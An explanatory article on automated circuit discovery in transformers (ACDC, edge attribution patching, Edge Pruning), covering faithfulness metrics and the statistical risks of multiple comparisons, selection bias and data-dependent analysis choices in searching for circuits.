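# Hypothesis search and overfitting in automated circuit discovery

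## Circuits, interventions and how programs search for them

Automated circuit discovery is a family of techniques for finding a small set of connections inside a trained neural network that reproduces one of the network's behaviours. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms a network runs by examining its parts. Researchers first did this work by hand, but since 2023 programs have taken over the most laborious step. A program can test tens of thousands of connections in an afternoon.

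Searching this quickly creates a risk of overfitting. Anyone who tries enough explanations on the same data will eventually find one that fits, whether or not it is true. A set of connections may score well because the network relies on it, or because the search picked up a chance pattern in the prompts, an effect of the settings or a weakness in the score. Telling these cases apart first requires knowing what the programs compute.

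### The network as a graph

Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one position in the prompt to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. Every component reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output back to it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component i as

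y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_{i−1})

where y_0 is the embedded prompt and the other terms are the outputs of everything upstream. Because the input is a plain sum, one can pick out any single term in it, namely what component j contributes to what component i reads. That contribution is an edge, j → i. The components together with their edges make up the computational graph.

Most of this literature studies GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each head has three inputs (the query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what information it takes from them), and the usual convention gives each input its own edges. This makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491, which is the figure given in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*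 (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024).

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) point out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that the user decides whether a node in the computational graph stands for a neuron, a head or something else. Nothing in the network determines this choice. Once it is made, a circuit is a subgraph that someone proposes as the part that carries out a given task, and everything outside the circuit is its complement.

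### One task, two prompts

The standard task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as a competent reader would. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 100,000 such sentences and found that it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured the strength of this preference by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to candidate words before converting them into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

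Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. In outline, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, a second group passes this on to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. People have since used this circuit as a reference for checking automated methods.

Finding which edges matter for the task requires comparing the network's runs on two prompts. The clean prompt is the sentence above, which calls for the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a near copy that does not. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, as in "When Mary and John went for a walk, Sally gave an apple to". The grammar, length and two candidate names stay the same, but without the repetition "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely as the next word. Any difference inside the network between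 the two runs must therefore be related to the repetition. The choice of corruption determines what the comparison can detect. Wang and colleagues substitute three unrelated names, which also removes the information about which names are candidates, so their comparison picks up more of the components involved in the task.

Ablation is the intervention that uses this contrast. It replaces the signal on an edge or component with something uninformative, and there are three usual choices:

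- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later components may depend on the signal's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average over a reference set of prompts. It removes what varies (which name a head is passing on) and keeps what is constant (that it is passing on a name at all).
- Resampling ablation, which many papers call interchange ablation or activation patching, substitutes the value that the same signal had on another prompt, normally the corrupted one. The network then receives a value that it really does produce on some input.

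With resampling, testing a whole circuit comes down to one rule. Write z_u for the output of component u in the current run, z′_u for its output on the corrupted prompt, and i_e for a switch that equals 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Each component v then receives

Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ]

summed over all edges e = (u, v) that lead into it. With every switch at 1 this is the full model on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 it is the full model on the corrupted prompt. Any circuit lies somewhere between.

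### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if its output stays close to the full model's when everything outside it is ablated. To put a number on this, let b be the full model's score on the clean prompts (for IOI, the logit difference), b′ its score on the corrupted prompts, and m the circuit's score on the clean prompts with the complement ablated. Hanna and colleagues define normalised faithfulness as

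(m − b′) / (b − b′)

Faithfulness is the circuit's change in task score between the corrupted and clean prompts, divided by the full model's change. If the full model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones has a faithfulness of 0.8. The empty circuit has a faithfulness of 0 and the whole graph has a faithfulness of 1. The ratio can exceed 1, and it has other oddities that matter a good deal when a program optimises it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance.

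The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for the next word:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) · log [ P(t) / Q(t) ]

Here P is the full model's probability distribution on the clean prompt, Q is the circuit's, and the sum runs over every word t in the vocabulary. A value of 0 means identical predictions, and larger values are worse. Logit difference compares only "Mary" and "John", so a circuit could preserve the difference between their logits while giving most of its probability to "the". KL divergence would detect this change. It also needs no task-specific metric, which makes it convenient for automation.

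Neither number guarantees that a circuit contains everything the network uses. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little compensated. They therefore added a second requirement, completeness, under which removing any subset K from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing alike. A circuit of 26 heads has too many subsets to check them all. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for the worst case found subsets with a discrepancy as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. How complete the circuit appeared therefore depended on how hard they searched for failures.

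### ACDC: cutting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), the program that gave the field its name. The user supplies a graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.

1. Begin with the full graph and order its nodes from output back to input.
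2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn and provisionally cut one, which means feeding the node that edge's value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Run the network and compute the KL divergence from the full model, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ compared with the graph just before the cut, make the cut permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. Continue until every node has had its turn, and return what is left.

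On the IOI prompts, the search first tests the edges that run directly into the output. Replacing a name mover's signal to the output with its signal from the "Sally" prompt should push the prediction away from "Mary", so the search keeps that edge. Making the same change to most of the other 156 edges into the output should have little effect, so the search removes those edges.

ACDC tests each cut against the current, partly pruned graph, so whether it removes an edge depends on which edges it removed earlier. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of visiting edges affected the results. The threshold τ limits the increase in divergence from each cut but puts no tight limit on the total, so thirty thousand cuts, each just under the threshold, can add up to a large divergence.

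ACDC's best-known success is on a task called Greater-Than, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. This is good evidence of precision, but only relative to the manually identified circuit, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such reference circuits probably include some superfluous edges and omit some important ones. ACDC's results also depended on which values replaced those of the removed edges. It was tested on two tiny transformers with known circuits, built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into network weights. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with values from corrupted prompts.

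### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a fresh run of the network for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the runs with an estimate from calculus. Suppose an edge carries the signal e_clean on the clean prompt and e_corr on the corrupted one, and let L be the task metric. To first order, swapping one signal for the other changes L by

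(e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the derivative is the one at the clean prompt. One forward pass on each prompt supplies the signals for all edges, and one backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients in training, supplies all the derivatives. Edge attribution patching (EAP) averages this score over prompt pairs, ranks the edges by its absolute size and keeps the top k. Three passes per prompt pair do the work of tens of thousands.

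A straight-line estimate can be badly off when the true response is curved. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the effects of actually patching each edge in a small model that completes Python documentation, and the scores explained only about 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27). Yet EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A crude estimate may still separate important edges from unimportant ones, which is enough for a top-k rule. EAP also cannot use KL divergence, because the unmodified network's divergence from itself at the clean prompt is zero. This is the minimum, so every derivative there is also zero.

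A milder form of the same trouble affects ordinary metrics. If the metric happens to be flat at the clean prompt, an edge scores near zero even though replacing its signal altogether would change the output. Hanna and colleagues fixed this with a technique called integrated gradients, and named the result EAP-IG. It averages the derivative over a series of blends between the two prompts:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ_{k=1…m} ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂z_v

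In this formula, z and z′ without subscripts are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the numerical form in which the network receives them. The derivative is with respect to the input of node v. For IOI, the blends run from the "Sally" sentence to the "John" sentence in m steps, and five steps were enough. KL divergence can be used again because its gradient is non-zero at the blended prompts.

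The gain was large on some tasks and absent on others. For subject–verb agreement (completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP kept heads while dropping all the edges that fed them. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

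EAP-IG remains in wide use. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) calls it the state of the art and proposes a refinement, CEAP, that weights each gradient by how far the signal actually moves during that step of the blend.

### Edge pruning: learning a mask

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge with the rest of the network left intact. In a circuit, nearly everything else is ablated, so an edge that seems to have little effect in the full model may be essential there. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore choose all the edges together. They search for the subgraph that minimises the average KL divergence from the full model while leaving out at least a fraction c of the edges.

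Gradient descent can't directly optimize a yes-or-no choice for each edge, so Edge Pruning lets each switch i_e take any value between 0 and 1. An edge whose switch is at 0.3 carries 30% of its current signal and 70% of its corrupted one. Training adjusts the switches while the network's weights stay frozen. The loss combines KL divergence with a penalty for keeping too many edges. After training, Edge Pruning rounds every switch to 0 or 1 using a cut-off such as 0.5, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

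Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, holding the circuit size at about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | KL, 200 prompts | Time, 200 prompts | KL, 100,000 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5 h 13 min | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 3 h 24 min |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 min | 0.20 | 51 min |

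Guessing at random between the two names gives a divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC circuit did worse than chance on this measure. The measure favors Edge Pruning, which trains on it directly. Edge Pruning also scales to large models. In CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 3.87 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated Boolean expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

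Papers differ on which method is best overall. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, hold that mask-learning methods tend to perform best and rank DiscoGP first. DiscoGP requires a circuit to work when everything outside it is set to zero. This test differs from the one Wu and colleagues have in mind, so the two rankings do not strictly conflict.

### The size of the search

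Each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges can be included or excluded, which gives 2^32,491, or roughly 10^9,780, possible subgraphs. Many of these never connect the prompt to the output. Limiting the size still leaves far too many to check, since there are about 10^210 ways to choose 68 edges, the number ACDC kept on the Greater-Than task, so every program examines only a tiny fraction of the candidates.

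An efficient shortcut is also unlikely. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a small circuit sufficient for a behaviour is NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. They also proved that efficient algorithms cannot guarantee even a near-smallest circuit. This is why the practical methods are all heuristics. These are worst-case results, and real trained networks could in principle be easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence suggests otherwise.

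A toy example from Hadad and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. A network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components by ⊕, so the duplicates cancel and the output is x₂. ACDC would prune this network one component at a time. It could remove the sixth, but removing any one of the other five changes the output, so the search would stop with five components even though the first alone gives the same output. To reach that smaller circuit, the program would have to remove several components at once, and the number of combinations to try quickly becomes unmanageable as networks get larger.

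Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be "minimal". A circuit is quasi-minimal if at least one component is indispensable, locally minimal if no single component can be removed, subset-minimal if no group of components can be removed, and cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit exists. A single greedy pass like ACDC's guarantees only quasi-minimality.

### Four ways to go wrong

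Bad circuits have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, offers a useful way to classify these causes. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher chooses a class of admissible explanations (here, subgraphs), a range of questions to answer with them (such as what the network outputs when everything outside the subgraph is ablated) and a measure of error (such as KL divergence). The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over all such questions. In practice, the researcher can measure the error only on a finite set of prompts.

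Estimation error is the gap that results from using a finite sample. If ACDC scores edges on a discovery set of 50 IOI sentences, another 50 sentences or another random seed might yield a different circuit. In the paper, estimation error also includes uncorrected multiple comparisons, that is, testing many hypotheses and keeping the ones that succeed.

When the hypothesis space is misspecified, even the best explanation in it fits badly. Suppose GPT-2 small handled IOI through a few neurons in each of many MLPs. In a graph whose smallest units are whole heads and whole MLPs, a faithful circuit would have to include many whole MLPs, so no search over subgraphs would return a circuit that is both small and faithful.

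Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. In the toy network, the first component alone computes x₂, and so do the second and fourth together (x₁ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂ = x₂), although the two circuits share no components. More data will not help choose between them, since both are correct on every possible input. Researchers measure the overlap between two circuits as intersection-over-union (IoU), the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Chen and colleagues report IOI circuits in GPT-2 with an IoU close to zero.

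Finally, researchers may measure one thing and make a claim about another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of showing that a concept can be read off a network's activations, then reporting that the network computes with it. In circuit discovery, a faithfulness of 0.9 on IOI shows that certain edges suffice on sentences from certain templates, when the rest of the network's activations come from an altered prompt. "This is how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects" is a much larger claim. It would need evidence about other sentences, other ablations and whether the network depends on those edges without intervention.

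## Picking the best of many candidates: multiple comparisons

A significance test at the 5% level produces a false positive one time in twenty when there is no effect to find. Most researchers accept that risk for a single test. But anyone who runs many tests and reports only the successes will accumulate false positives, and this is the multiple-comparisons problem. If m tests are independent and none of the effects exists, the probability of at least one false positive is

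1 − (1 − α)^m

where α is the level of each test. This exceeds 64% for 20 tests and 99% for 100, as *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) points out. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small it is practically 1.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration comes from neuroscience. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan, and researchers commonly test each one for a response to some task. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, tested a salmon this way. They bought it dead at a market and scanned it an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. During the scan, they showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was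 feeling.

Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight should pass by chance alone. No voxel passed after standard corrections for multiple comparisons, even when the researchers relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%.

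These corrections were already available in every major analysis package. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that only 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* had used one, and that only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session had. Many of the others relied on a strict-looking threshold and a minimum cluster size. Bennett and colleagues objected that people applied the same cut-offs to 15,000 voxels and to 45,000, although the larger set has three times as many opportunities for false positives.

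*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, by giving it random weights and running it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in its activations correlate with whether a review is positive at p < 0.05, although the network is untrained. The paper deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons, which it says would probably remove these results, and treats this as the easy case. In harder cases, an effect is well above chance but just as strong in a random network as in a trained one, and correcting for the number of tests does not address this.

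### Two error rates

Corrections differ in the kind of error they limit. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the whole set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below α by running each of the m tests at level α/m. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities, which here is m × α/m = α. This holds however the tests depend on one another. When they are strongly correlated, as neighbouring voxels are, the correction is stricter than necessary and misses real effects. Shi and colleagues (2024) already use Bonferroni in their hypothesis tests for circuits.

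Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need protection against even one error. Someone screening chemicals for a possible drug can tolerate a few false leads if most of the leads are good. Let R be the number of effects declared significant and V the number of those that do not exist. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, counted as 0 when R is 0. To keep it below a chosen level q, their procedure runs as follows:

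1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ to p_m.
2. Find the largest i for which p_i ≤ (i/m) · q.
3. Declare the i smallest p-values significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two heart-attack treatments that compared 15 outcomes. The five smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201, and the fourth was for mortality. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033 for every outcome, so only the first three results are significant. Benjamini and Hochberg compare the fourth p-value with (4/15) × 0.05 = 0.0133, which makes the mortality result significant too. The fifth exceeds its threshold of 0.0167, and all the larger p-values exceed theirs.

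Their proof covers independent tests, but edge scores computed on the same prompts are not independent. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli is safer because it is valid under any dependence. It divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 11 for m = 32,500 edges. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses this variant on circuits of biological neurons, where 80 cells have 6,320 possible directed connections and uncorrected tests at 5% would yield about 316 false ones.

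### Thirty-two thousand edges

Suppose a network has 32,500 edges, none of which affects the task, and a program keeps every edge that passes a test at the 5% level. On average it will keep 1,625 edges, more than many published circuits contain. ACDC's Greater-Than circuit has 68 edges, and Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit.

A Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.05/32,500, or about 1.5 in a million. In a standard two-sided test, an edge's average effect would have to be about 4.8 times its standard error, compared with about 2 without the correction.

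Now suppose that 325 of the edges matter and the tests detect all of them. The uncorrected program returns those 325 along with about 1,609 others, so 83% of the edges in its circuit are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% returns about 342 edges, of which 17 are false. Bonferroni would include a false edge in at most one search in twenty, but it would probably miss some of the 325, since weak real effects rarely reach its threshold of 4.8 standard errors.

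### The best of a thousand circuits

Selecting among whole circuits causes a different problem. The winner's score is too high, even if every candidate has a real effect.

If 1,000 candidate circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.03, most will score between 0.74 and 0.86. The largest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 0.80 + 3.24 × 0.03 ≈ 0.90. Reporting this figure would overstate the circuit's faithfulness by about 0.10, and a second measurement on new prompts would most likely give about 0.80.

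Researchers usually score every candidate on the same prompts, which reduces the bias. If the prompts happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so only the part of the error specific to each candidate affects which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected score, independent errors | Winner's expected score, ρ = 0.9 |
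|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Candidates from a single search often share most of their edges, so a high correlation is plausible. But the shared error remains. If the prompts were easy, every score in the comparison is too high, including the winner's.

Choosing the best-scoring candidate is still worthwhile when the candidates differ in true faithfulness. Suppose true faithfulness varies around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the measurement error is independent and has the same standard deviation. The winner of 1,000 candidates will then score about 0.94 and have a true faithfulness of about 0.87, so about half of its lead over the average candidate is real.

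The same thing happens to individual edges. Suppose cutting an edge truly changes the logit difference by 0.02, the measurement has a standard error of 0.01, and the program keeps edges that score above 0.03. It will keep this edge only when the error adds at least 0.01, which happens about 16% of the time, and the average measured effect in those cases is 0.035. Every time the edge enters the circuit, its reported importance is too large. A stricter threshold makes this worse, because a weak edge then needs a larger error to pass. Bennett and colleagues therefore treat inflated estimates as a separate error from multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction reduces the number of false edges but doesn't correct the effect sizes of those that remain. Measuring the remaining edges again on separate prompts corrects their effect sizes.

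### Where the randomness comes from

A brain scanner is noisy, and two scans of the same salmon would differ. A network run twice on the same prompt, with the same intervention, gives the same output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this point and concludes that randomness enters only when someone samples the inputs and the interventions. For circuit discovery, this means two things:

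- The prompts are a sample, and an edge's average effect on them differs from its average over all the sentences that the templates could produce.
- So are their corrupted partners. Replacing the second "John" with "Sally" gives one value for an edge's effect, and replacing it with "Peter" may give another.

Gradient approximation adds another kind of error. EAP is deterministic for a given set of prompts, but the size of its error varies from prompt to prompt. Averaging over many prompts removes some of this error, but not the error from a metric that is flat on every clean prompt.

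If sampling is the problem, a larger sample should help, and one can calculate by how much. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a standard bound: to estimate its average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to sample

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For a single circuit, an error of 0.03 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2,050. To make the guarantee hold for 1,000 circuits at once, including whichever one wins, Bonferroni replaces δ with δ/1,000, and n rises only to about 5,900. Even covering all 10^210 possible circuits of 68 edges would take about 270,000 prompts, because n grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Searching widely is therefore affordable if prompts are plentiful, as they are for tasks like IOI where a program generates them from templates. It is much riskier with the few dozen or few hundred prompts that a slow method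 can handle.

### What a threshold on effect size controls

An important limit of the salmon analogy is that almost no edge in a trained network has an effect of exactly zero, whereas the fish's voxels really did not respond to the photographs. Replacing any signal changes the numbers downstream at least slightly, so with enough prompts, nearly every edge would correctly test as significantly different from zero. The example above, with its 1,625 false edges, describes an idealised network in which many edges have exactly zero effect.

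It is more useful to ask whether an edge's average effect, over all the prompts the task covers, exceeds some minimum size that matters. A false inclusion is then an edge whose true effect is below that minimum but whose measured effect is above it. ACDC's threshold τ resembles this minimum, but it is applied to the measured effect without accounting for the measurement's uncertainty.

Suppose that on 50 prompts every unimportant edge has a true effect two standard errors below τ. About 2.3% of them, or some 740 edges in GPT-2 small, will have measured effects above τ by chance. With the same τ but 200 prompts, the standard error halves, so the gap becomes four standard errors and only about one edge will exceed τ. Bennett and colleagues' criticism of fixed cut-offs in brain imaging applies here too.

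ACDC's circuits are not necessarily mostly noise. On Greater-Than, manual work had already found every edge ACDC kept, so the threshold evidently held false inclusions to a low number. But users cannot infer an error rate from τ. Converting ACDC into a series of proper significance tests would also be awkward, because Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the hypotheses are known in advance, while ACDC tests each edge in a graph that depends on its earlier cuts.

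A top-k rule, which EAP uses, offers even less protection because it returns k edges whatever their scores are. In a network where no edge mattered, all k would be false positives.

### How much edge scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the sampling noise. For IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they patched every edge on one prompt at a time and recorded how each edge's effect varied across prompts. The standard deviation was often close to half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used EAP's estimates instead of actual patching.

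They take this as a sign that finding stable circuits from a finite sample is precarious. The figures are less alarming for any single edge, because discovery methods average over prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean and there are 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is a tenth of the average, so the edge is easy to distinguish from one with no effect. But where many edges have similar averages, a 10% error is enough to reorder them, and a small difference in score then decides whether an edge near the threshold is included in the circuit.

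To see how far this changes the final circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement (bootstrapping) and ran the whole EAP-IG pipeline on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average IoU of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. For two circuits of equal size, this means that 28% of the edges in one are missing from the other. The IoU varied widely by model and task. In GPT-2 small, it was 1.00 for subject–verb agreement and 0.67 for IOI, while in Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and newer model from Meta, it was 0.39 for IOI.

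Some of the low values probably reflect how small the circuits were. When Méloux and colleagues compared settings on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an IoU of only 0.56. The figure of 28% is also not a rate of false inclusion, because an edge found in only one of two circuits may have been wrongly left out of the other.

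In another of their results, only 464 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small appeared in any of 330 Greater-Than circuits, for which they also varied the method's settings. If the programs had picked edges at random from the whole graph, many thousands would have appeared. About half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits, and only a handful in more than 80%. So chance seems mainly to affect which of a few hundred plausible edges are selected. Even edges picked by chance from this group may be useful. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that edges specific to the circuits from one set of inputs still helped on the others.

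One response is to use the variation when choosing edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, bootstrap the attribution scores and favour edges whose scores are consistent across resamples. Together with two other changes to edge selection, this gave more faithful circuits on several tasks of a public benchmark. Favouring consistent edges should reduce the number selected because of a few unusual prompts, but it can't remove an error that recurs in every resample, such as one caused by a flat gradient.

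### Best of ten in "Query Circuits"

Some methods select the highest-scoring circuit by design. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one prompt, such as a multiple-choice exam question from MMLU. Scoring edges on a single prompt is unreliable, so they also score them on up to nine paraphrases. Each version of the question yields a candidate circuit of the same size. They run all the candidates on the original question and keep the most faithful one.

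Their measure of faithfulness, in the notation introduced earlier, is

1 − min( |b − m| / |b − b′|, 1 )

The metric equals 1 when the circuit's score m matches the full model's score b, and decreases equally whether m is too high or too low by a given amount. On MMLU, the winning circuits averaged about 0.6 with 5,000 edges, 1.3% of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to do as well.

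In these results, Wu and Barez report the same score that they use to pick the winner, without first rescoring the winner on fresh prompts. A score for one prompt and one corrupted partner has no sampling error, so a circuit that scores 0.6 does reproduce that much of the model's behaviour on that question. But selection is a concern if the claim is that the circuit shows how the model arrived at its answer, because one of ten candidates may match the output by coincidence. Wu and Barez also observe that the reported score can only rise as the number of paraphrases grows. Their comparison with EAP-IG is uneven too, because their method gets ten attempts and EAP-IG gets one.

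They did test how much the extra attempts help on their own. The best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 on MMLU's astronomy questions until the circuits exceeded 50,000 edges, so selection among random circuits does not explain a score of 0.6. In a closer comparison, they made nine variants of the original question's circuit by replacing 10% or 30% of its edges with random ones, then kept the best. This also had some success at finding small, faithful circuits, though paraphrases did better. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from having several attempts near a reasonable starting point.

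The most persuasive evidence comes from a measurement that was not used to select the circuits. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias and for which the best of ten circuits scored above 0.8. Within each circuit, they identified internal features related to gender and set them to zero in the model. Zeroing the features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for those from the worst. A circuit that had scored best by chance would not be expected to do better on this second test. The result covers one small model and one kind of prompt. Because it compares the best circuits with the worst, it also doesn't show how much better the best circuit is than a typical candidate.

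## Choices made along the way: the garden of forking paths

A researcher can run a single analysis, report it honestly and still have a raised risk of a false positive. The risk comes from choices that would have gone differently had the data looked different. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, named this problem after a story by Jorge Luis Borges. They write y for the data, T for a statistical test and φ for all the decisions about how to carry it out, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. They then distinguish four procedures:

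- A fixed test, T(y), which leaves nothing to decide.
- A pre-chosen test, T(y; φ), where the researcher settles φ before seeing the data.
- A data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)), where the researcher runs one test but would have run another on different data.
- Fishing, where the researcher runs many tests, T(y; φ₁) to T(y; φ_J), and reports the best.

A program that scores thousands of edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones is fishing in this sense, and corrections for multiple comparisons exist for that case. Gelman and Loken think human researchers seldom fish and that data-dependent tests are far more common. They regret having used the word "fishing", because people who know they ran only one test conclude that the criticism does not apply to them.

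Their main illustration is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. The expected pattern might appear only among men, which fits the theory if men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits if women are more sensitive to context. Someone who notices the pattern among men will test the men, and this will feel like the only sensible analysis. Suppose no effect exists and tests on men and women would be independent, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who looks at the data first and then tests only the group with the stronger pattern has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of a false positive, the same as someone who runs both tests and reports the better one.

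### Choices in a circuit study

Circuit discovery offers many such choices. The table lists five of them for the IOI task, with a few ordinary options for each.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | zero, mean, resampling | 3 |
| Metric | logit difference, KL divergence, accuracy | 3 |
| Granularity | whole components, single edges | 2 |
| Circuit size | 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the graph | 4 |
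| Corrupted prompt | one new name, three new names, the two names exchanged | 3 |

Together these make 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 216 pipelines. A researcher must also decide which sentence templates to use and whether to drop prompts the model gets wrong. With two options for each, the total is 864.

Researchers can easily take a fork without noticing. Someone who ranks edges by their EAP scores may keep 60 because the scores drop sharply after the 60th, when another sample of prompts would have put the drop after the 200th. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a choice made when some results were already known. The paper tests its circuits with mean ablation and reports that, in early results, even one of the two conditions of causal scrubbing, a stricter test, was much harder to satisfy. It also gives a reason that does not depend on those results, which is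 that mean ablation leads to more complete circuits than activation patching. Without such a disclosure, readers cannot tell whether a choice came before or after the results.

Bayat Makou and colleagues wanted to compare circuits for rare and common words without choosing a separate ACDC threshold for each group, so they chose one on a control set that mixed words of all frequencies and applied it to every group. Using the next threshold up or down changed the circuits' size by a factor of two or three, but changed the researchers' measure of how well circuits transfer between groups by at most 5.5 percentage points.

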